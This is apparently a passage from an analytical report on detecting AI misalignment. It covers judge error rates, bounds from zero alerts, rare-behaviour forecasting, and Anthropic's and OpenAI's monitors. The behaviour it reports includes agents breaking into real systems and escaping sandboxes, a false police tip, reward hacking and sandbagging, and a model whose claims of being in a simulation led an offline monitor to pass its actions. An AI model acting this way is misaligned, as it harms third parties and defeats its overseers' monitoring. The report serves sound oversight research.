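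The trend is also hard to interpret because the number of agent sessions is unknown. Monthly incidents rose from 65 to 319, a factor of 4.9, while posts that passed the first screening rose by a factor of only 1.7. But developers released several new agents during those months. If people ran five times as many agent sessions at the end as at the start, the rate per session would not have risen.

False positives are another concern, because the scoring model had to find a few hundred cases among more than 180,000 posts. If it wrongly gave 0.3% of the posts a score of 5 or more, about 550 of the 895 reports counted before the researchers merged duplicates would be false positives. The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts, where it agreed with a consensus of two human reviewers at least as well as the reviewers agreed with each other. That is a good result for ranking posts, but a sample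 of 52 is too small to detect an error rate of 0.3%.

A constant false-positive rate wouldn't explain the rise, because false incidents would have grown only as much as the posts did, by 1.7 times. The share of screened posts that became incidents roughly tripled, so either real incidents became more common or people began posting better evidence of them.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

Any rate measured by a judge mixes true flags with false ones. If the true rate is θ, the judge's sensitivity is s and its false-positive rate is f, then the measured rate is

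m = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (m − f) / (s − f).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the statisticians who published it in 1978. The table applies it to Transluce's 1.9%, using assumed values of s and f rather than values measured from Transluce's judge.

| Assumed f | True rate if s = 80% | True rate if s = 40% | Share of flags that are correct if s = 80% |
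|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4% | 4.8% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1.8% | 3.5% | 74% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 48% |
| 1.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Halving the sensitivity roughly doubles the estimate, but a false-positive rate of only 1.9% would explain every flag. A test with no false flags on 100 harmless sessions couldn't rule out a rate that high.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones (3.2%). Those are respectable results, but a measured rate of 1.9%, corrected for the same error rates, would become −1.5%. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate turns negative whenever the measured rate is below the false-positive rate. A negative estimate means that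 the data are compatible with no true cases, or that the judge's error rates were different in the new data.

Checking the flags directly is easier because it requires no estimate of f. If people read all the flagged sessions and confirm 75% of them, confirmed cases make up 1.4% of all sessions. Dividing by an assumed sensitivity of 80% gives a true rate of 1.8%. To avoid assuming a sensitivity, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of unflagged sessions. If they read 300 and found no severe cases, up to 1% of unflagged sessions could still contain them, so the true rate would be between about 1.4% and 2.4%, ignoring other sampling errors.

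*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction also becomes unstable when s and f are close. If s is 30% and f is 10%, an error of one percentage point in the measured rate moves the corrected rate by five points. Applying one judge's error rates to several models also requires the judge to be equally accurate on all of them, but it may be less accurate on a model that writes more persuasive reports, which could be harder to catch overselling its work.

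Sampling error is larger than it looks when a few users supply many of the cases. The study of AI reviewers resampled whole papers instead of single pairs of comments, because pairs from one paper aren't independent. Transluce's equivalent would be to resample users. A random resample leaves out any given user 37% of the time and includes that user at least twice 26% of the time. The estimate would vary between about 1% and nearly 4%, depending on how often the resample included the user with almost half of the severe cases. Treating 8,000 sessions as independent would give a misleadingly narrow range of 1.6% to 2.2%.

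### What zero cases prove

OpenAI's zero at the highest severity level needs a different calculation. If dangerous cases occur independently at rate θ, the chance of seeing none in n cases is (1 − θ)^n. This falls to 5% when θ is about 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on the rate. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the detector catches only a share s of the dangerous cases, the bound rises to

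3 / (ns).

The next table applies it to ten million trajectories with no highest-level alert. The sensitivities are again assumptions.

| Assumed sensitivity to scheming | Upper bound on the rate | Cases compatible with zero alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 in 10 million | 3 |
| 80% | 3.75 in 10 million | About 4 |
| 10% | 3 in 1 million | 30 |
| 1% | 3 in 100,000 | 300 |

The last column is 3/s regardless of traffic. Monitoring ten times as many trajectories without an alert would lower the bound on the rate, but the larger total could contain just as many undetected cases. OpenAI would need evidence of higher sensitivity to lower the possible number of undetected cases. Tarre reports that its latest monitor scored perfectly on a test where agents tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI considers that test easier than real use in several ways.

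Sensitivity can be zero for ordinary reasons. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders. The automatic gate meant to catch failures passed all 100 conversations in one batch. By the rule of three, that would suggest a failure rate below about 3%, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in the same conversations. The gate could fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and nobody had connected it to the language model that judged quality. In a set of 220 conversations, that model noted a suspected bug in 125, but the gate passed every one.

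No formula can correct a zero like that, because the gate would output the same thing whatever the true rate. A developer can check for the problem by sending known dangerous transcripts through the whole system, from the first score to the alert a person receives. OpenAI's deliberate tests did some of this at the moderate level.

The bound also assumes that cases are independent. Ten million trajectories may come from only a few models, and scheming, if it arises, is likely to be a property of a whole model. If the trajectories came from five models and none schemed, the upper bound on the share of models that scheme would be 45%, even with a perfect detector. Similar tasks cause a milder version of this problem. If every thousand trajectories were near copies of one task, ten million would provide only about as much information as 10,000 independent ones.

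A bound from old traffic doesn't apply to a new model or setting either. Later in 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. The ordinary coding sessions that OpenAI had already monitored without a top-level alert could not have put an upper bound on the chance of this, however many there were.

### Forecasting behaviour that has not yet appeared

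The rule of three treats every clean answer alike, although some queries may have come much closer than others to producing a dangerous one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Erik Jones and colleagues, accounts for this by estimating each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. The estimate comes either from the probability the model gives to a particular dangerous answer or from sampling many answers to the same query. The paper then extrapolates from the riskiest queries in a small test to the riskiest one likely to appear in a much larger deployment.

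The method relies on a regularity in extreme values. If p is an elicitation probability, each query gets the score

ψ = −log(−log p).

For the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 0.1%, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 1%. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies −log p by two thirds, so the predicted probability is 4.6% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer could use this method to forecast a serious failure even if every answer in its test had been harmless.

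The main tests involved requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider comparison, with tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were within that range. The average error in that comparison was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of 50, so some forecasts were far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries had an average error of 2.4 orders. It also made the more dangerous mistake, underestimating the risk, 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

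Jones and colleagues also tried forecasting misaligned choices. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The cases that matter most are those where no prompt in the small test had made the misaligned choice more likely than not. In those cases the average error was 14 points, slightly better than the simpler method's 18. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it does as an agent.

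The forecasts covered deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, but a real deployment could be a million times its size. The method also assumes that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. If users change their habits or attackers adapt to the model, the fitted line may no longer apply.

Newer methods are meant to estimate rare probabilities with less extrapolation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks the path to a rare event into stages and multiplies the chances of passing each one. If there are six stages and a tenth of the outputs that reach each stage pass it, the event has a probability of one in a million, and a few thousand samples could be enough to estimate it. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event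 Estimation in Language Models*, instead repeatedly shift sampling towards partly written answers for which the model's internal activity suggests the event is more likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses an altered, unsafe version of the model to find harmful outputs more often. The last two methods need access to the model's internals, which an outside auditor may not have.

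All of these methods depend on the prompts that a developer tries. The year 2024 triggered one of Anthropic's sleeper agents, so a developer could sample millions of its answers to prompts set in 2023, correctly estimate a tiny risk for those prompts and still have no warning of how it would behave on prompts set in 2024.

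## How developers place detectors across training, audit and deployment

In 2025, Anthropic published *Putting up Bumpers*, a plan for catching misalignment that its training methods fail to prevent. The developer fine-tunes a model into an assistant and audits it at several points along the way, using many methods at once. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, rewinds training as far as necessary and tries again with a changed method. The developer keeps monitoring the model after release and, if there is a serious warning, looks for the cause again.

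The plan relies on about half a dozen methods that mostly fail independently, so no single method has to be reliable. Suppose each of six methods catches 40% of misaligned models and flags 5% of aligned ones, with independent errors. Together they would miss only 4.7% of misaligned models but flag 26% of aligned ones, and more if the developer repeated the audits at several checkpoints.

Rewinding training at every flag would therefore discard a lot of good work, so under the plan, staff investigate first. They might read training logs, test several checkpoints or run a more expensive version of the test that raised the flag.

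According to the essay, many findings will be ambiguous. Behavioural tests can't clearly distinguish mistakes from intended bad behaviour, and tests of internal activity lose detail when researchers translate what a network computes into a concept such as a goal. Repeatedly rewinding training also selects for models that pass the tests. Anthropic recommends having researchers who know all the tests try to build a misaligned model that passes them. Success would show that the tests are inadequate, but failure would be only weak evidence of safety, because so many other misaligned models are possible.

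### Checks during training

Anthropic gives Claude 3.7 as an early example of the plan in use. The company found reward hacking on coding tasks when it evaluated partly trained versions, and partly corrected it by adjusting its fine-tuning. But Anthropic's later *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company didn't detect this tendency until late in training.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had developed two unwanted habits. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and it was adding excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from before these habits appeared and changed the training environments (the tasks and scoring rules from which the model learns). Neither habit was dangerous in itself,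 so the company was acting on precursors to dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic had more trouble with flags on the environments themselves. By spring 2026, it was producing environments too fast for its staff to check all the ones its automated monitors flagged. Reviewers dismissed some correct flags as false positives, which left flawed environments in training. Axelsson predicted that people would make this kind of mistake when most alarms are false, but Anthropic doesn't report what share of its flags were false, so overwork could explain it equally well. In April the company froze changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the review process. It flagged over 10% of the environments in use and reinstated them only after fixing them.

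Anthropic also tests partly trained models for its system cards, the reports it publishes with each release. In one such test, quoted in Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, researchers drew 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability evaluations from four versions of the model: two partly trained snapshots, the final model, and a version trained only to be helpful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each transcript for signs of deliberate underperformance (sandbagging) and for anything else unusual, and a researcher reviewed its reasoning wherever the scores passed a low threshold. They found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6. But if each version supplied 250 transcripts, the sample could have missed sandbagging that occurred in 1.2% of one version's transcripts, even with a perfect grader.

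Anthropic assessed both Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 using reports from pilot users, automated monitoring of internal use, a review of training data and an automated behavioural audit. Some of this evidence came from employees using the models, so internal use must have started before each assessment was complete. An audit at that point can stop a bad public release, but it comes too late to prevent harm inside the company.

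*Putting up Bumpers* assumes that the detection methods fail independently. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* questions this because the evaluators come largely from the same model family as the model under test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It also argues that the card underestimates how often the model recognises that it is being tested.

### What pre-release tests missed

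OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described failures that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not captured. They occurred while OpenAI was trying out a model that could work alone for long periods. OpenAI had told the model to post one test's results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions said to post them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up on that step. In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem.

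OpenAI found these failures because it was monitoring a small internal deployment, and it then paused access. Many of its controls judged one action at a time, which can miss a harmful sequence. Its new monitor checks the whole trajectory and can pause the session and ask the user to check. A false alarm then causes only a short interruption, which is a reason to set the threshold low. OpenAI deliberately started with a cautious version of the monitor.

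To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a few situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses minor, but it published no counts. All the situations had gone wrong before, so the test gives little indication of how often the monitor would interrupt harmless work.

The more serious incidents of 2026 took longer to find.

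| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack on 16 July; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July |
| Three Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts that began on 23 July |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a real system | January | Anthropic, in August, while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator |
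| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to the police | 18 July | Anthropic, on 28 September |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Anthropic stopped all cyber evaluations on the first day of the review, after finding transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. In each of the four break-ins, Claude had been told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a mistake in a partner's test environment had left access open.

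Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that the first review found six affected runs among 141,006, a base rate of about one in 23,500. A detector with perfect sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have flagged those six and 141 harmless runs, so only about 4% of its flags would have been correct. The review also overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, including the one that contained the January incident.

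Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. The first stage selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those in the second. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Those incidents comprised seven runs, so about one in 1.3 million of the transcripts Claude reviewed contained a known break-in. A first stage with such a low PPV is practical only because a model can review the transcripts it selects.

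Finding four out of four known incidents is compatible with a sensitivity as low as 47%. Anthropic also knew what those incidents looked like, so the result could overstate how well the search would find unfamiliar ones.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder misbehaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. One of these submissions was a false tip to the police about an unsolved homicide. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the police treated the tip as spam and never forwarded it to their crime centre. They said it was unacceptable that detecting and reporting it took more than two months. Anthropic has since extended an internet cutoff to all its internal evaluations, which limits the harm even if no detector works.

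Outsiders have found some misbehaviour too. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce recorded agents, thought to be OpenAI's, making a crude and unsuccessful attack on the US Department of Education's website.

Anthropic's pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as the break-ins. Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that could not be solved within its permitted scope and that gave mixed signs about whether the environment was real. In a simulated test of this kind that Anthropic built later, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

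A good overall audit score did not guarantee a good result on this scenario. Anthropic had described Opus 5 as its most aligned model on the automated audit, ahead of Sonnet 5, but Sonnet 5 took severely harmful actions in only 12% of runs here. In a separate test of sandbox escapes, Opus 5 attempted to escape in 15% of runs, compared with 26% for Sonnet 5. Anthropic warns that the exact ranking of models depends on details of the automated auditor. When the models concluded that these tests were simulations, they were right, so the rates may not carry over to real systems.

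### OpenAI's staged monitor

In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI introduced a multi-stage monitor, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Classifiers first read the model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.

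If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the flag is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the pause as immediate if they can't, but OpenAI doesn't say that the activity stops automatically if staff fail to act.

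The monitor covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. Since 7 August, it has also had to cover every use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. It adds about 20% to the inference compute (computing power spent running models) of the activity it covers. Most of that probably goes to the investigators, since the classifiers can read activity that the model generates anyway. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that OpenAI hasn't said what share of its total compute it now monitors.

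OpenAI published no sensitivity or false-positive rate for any stage. An invented example shows why both stages matter. Suppose 100 out of a million sessions are dangerous. The classifiers send 95% of the dangerous sessions and 10% of the harmless ones to the investigators, who raise an alert on 90% of the dangerous sessions they receive and 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| System | Dangerous sessions caught | False alerts | PPV |
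|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators on every session | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Classifiers, then investigators | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |

The first stage removes 90% of both the false alerts and the investigators' work, but it loses 4.5 dangerous sessions. It would remove fewer false alerts if the same harmless sessions tended to trigger both stages.

If errors were independent across tokens, the classifiers would need a false-positive rate of roughly one in a million per token to flag only about 10% of harmless 100,000-token sessions.

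OpenAI's rule for staff favours pausing. If they must be 95% sure that a flag is false before continuing work, OpenAI is treating a missed danger as 19 times as bad as an unnecessary pause. It doesn't define "conclusively", so the actual ratio could be higher or lower.

The response could take up to an hour, which may be too slow. When Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software, the package was available for less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. A false alarm usually means losing one test run, so Anthropic can let the classifier act without waiting for a human decision.

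### Reasoning that misleads the monitor

After the break-ins, Anthropic checked which of its monitors would have caught them. Two of the monitors protect its public products: cyber classifiers, which stop people from using Claude for hacking, and auto mode, which blocks dangerous actions by coding agents. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards. The table gives the share of the model's actions or turns that each would have flagged.

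| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, reading actions only | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged, share not given |

The cyber classifiers would have stopped every session, because a single flag ends a session. But they also flagged many turns from before the models reached the internet, when the models were doing the exercise as intended. Anthropic doesn't use these classifiers in hacking evaluations because they raise so many flags there. If they flag almost every session, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and a flag gives almost no information about whether the model has left the exercise.

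Auto mode did badly on the internal research model, probably because auto mode's instructions allow hacking exercises and the transcript looked like one. Anthropic says its new blocking monitors reliably catch all these behaviours, but it built them in response to the same incidents.

The offline monitor missed Mythos 5's activity because the model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, and the monitor classified the activity as allowed on that basis. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the user's messages, the model's actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%.

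Removing the reasoning would have had the opposite effect for the internal research model. The monitor probably caught that incident only because the model's reasoning identified the harm. A developer could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and accept a flag from either version, which would have caught all three incidents. Anthropic reports no false-positive rate for either version, so it is unclear how much extra work this would create.

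OpenAI said in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor, which leaves the company's staged system more dependent on the model's internal activity and records of its actions. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had acknowledged in August that a model's reasoning doesn't always reflect its motives accurately. Fortune reports that OpenAI designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning. Anthropic accidentally trained on its models' reasoning, which it traced to faults in its training software.

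### Early signs in Anthropic's training records

Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 insisted it was in a simulation because of biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing its task. Milder forms had appeared during training, when models recognised a rule and then talked themselves out of following it. Anthropic measured how often this happened. To help assess whether an early-stage detector could have warned the company about Mythos 5, the next table compares the rates late in training with the results of the simulated hacking exercise.

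| Model | Training episodes with mild biased reasoning | Exercise runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 2.6% | 21% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.0% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 2.5% | 33% |

Mythos 5 had the lowest rate of the precursor and by far the highest rate of severe behaviour. A detector that compared models by this precursor would have ranked it the safest of the four. The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different mixtures of tasks, but it suggests that resemblance to the danger is a poor reason to choose a precursor.

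A narrower sign was more promising. In some computer-use tasks, models did reckless or dishonest things and excused them by saying the website was only a simulation. Mythos 5 did this in about 0.65% of episodes early in training and 0.14% late in training. The late rate was 0.022% for Mythos 5.1, but 0.21% for Opus 5, which is higher than for Mythos 5. Anthropic gives an early rate only for Mythos 5, and it made all these measurements after the incidents, when it knew what to look for.

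There is stronger evidence that reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour. Anthropic deliberately trained an Opus model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model would break out of its sandbox, attack other systems and tamper with its own reward. When Anthropic tested it on a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, it carried out the attack in 38% of runs, whereas eight ordinary Claude models never did.

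This supports watching for reward hacking during training and correcting the environments that encourage it. It doesn't give the positive predictive value (PPV) of a reward-hacking flag, because Anthropic gave the model far more opportunity to learn cheating than a normal run would. A model can also be unsafe without carrying out this attack, since Mythos 5 scored zero on it and had already broken into a real system.

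### What a flag must show before anyone acts

Developers also disagree about how much evidence should justify an expensive response. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* predicts that signals from a model's internal activity will rarely be enough to persuade a company to withdraw the model. Suppose a deception probe fires whenever the model has a fake chance to escape, but the model never does anything wrong. The essay predicts that the people in charge would remain unconvinced, even if the probe's method had good theoretical and experimental support. They would want to see bad behaviour that many people can understand, and even that might not persuade them.

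That prediction is about how persuasive the evidence is, which is separate from how strong it is. By Bayes' rule, a probe's flag should change the odds of danger as much as a bad action with the same likelihood ratio. But nobody has measured the likelihood ratio of a probe for scheming on confirmed natural cases. A manager could therefore reasonably object to halting a major project because of a probe's flag, although waiting for bad behaviour gives up the lead time that makes early detection attractive.

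Redwood Research still sees uses for internal signals. They can help researchers find situations where the model visibly misbehaves, although a hard enough search might make any model look bad. They can also justify less demanding precautions, taken by staff who accept the evidence, and could trigger a company's existing commitments. One commenter on the essay suggested that interpretability researchers learn to explain their evidence more convincingly.

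*Putting up Bumpers* sets a lower threshold. Anthropic would react if a warning sign led well-informed experts to believe that a model was less well aligned than expected, or that it had a non-negligible chance of being severely misaligned. But the essay doesn't quantify "non-negligible", and it says these judgements must account for competition and regulation. A company that thinks its rivals are taking much greater risks could therefore decide to investigate less.

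The two positions are easier to reconcile if the evidence required depends on the response. A classifier reading OpenAI's models can trigger an automated investigation without any behavioural evidence. A pause comes only after investigators examine the agent's actions, and the rule for staff is a commitment made in advance. Similarly, Anthropic gave up three days of training over odd notes and caveats, while OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning followed a real break-in and worrying capability tests.

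Weak signs of misalignment are easy to discount, as Anthropic did when choosing between two versions of Mythos 5. It trained one version with a few tasks that rewarded the model for stopping at a legitimate obstacle, and the other without them. The version without the tasks did slightly worse on alignment evaluations, but the difference was within the usual variation between runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now thinks leaving out the tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

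Weighing the harm of each possible mistake might have favoured the first version even on the evidence available then. Suppose a serious fault had a 10% chance before anyone saw the scores, and the slightly worse scores were twice as likely with a fault as without one. The odds of a fault would rise from 1:9 to 2:9. Choosing the first version would then be right if releasing a faulty model was more than 4.5 times as bad as giving up the extra usability unnecessarily, assuming that the first version would have avoided the fault. A result that is not statistically significant can therefore still justify a precaution that gives up little.

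Even when bad behaviour is clear, its cause can be disputed. On 30 July, Anthropic described Claude's break-ins as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in its reasoning. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models were also misaligned, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. Its researchers had replayed parts of the transcripts with the evidence altered to make the setting look more real, and Mythos 5's behaviour did not meaningfully change until that evidence became unambiguous. Measurements of internal activity weakly supported the same conclusion. Redwood Research expects such measurements to play this secondary role.

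Formal safety frameworks have been clearer about dangerous capabilities than about misalignment. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that when OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, its Preparedness Framework required it to slow development until it had suitable safeguards. OpenAI didn't have to prove that Astra had the ability, so the burden of proof resembled the one in its 30-minute rule. Neither that rule nor the bumpers plan gives a numerical threshold for misalignment.

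The US government's response so far deals with what happens after an incident. On 9 October, according to The Insider, the Trump administration told AI companies to notify those affected by incidents involving their models and to fix the problems. A company can do this only once it has discovered the incident, and Anthropic took 72 days to discover the one involving the police tip.
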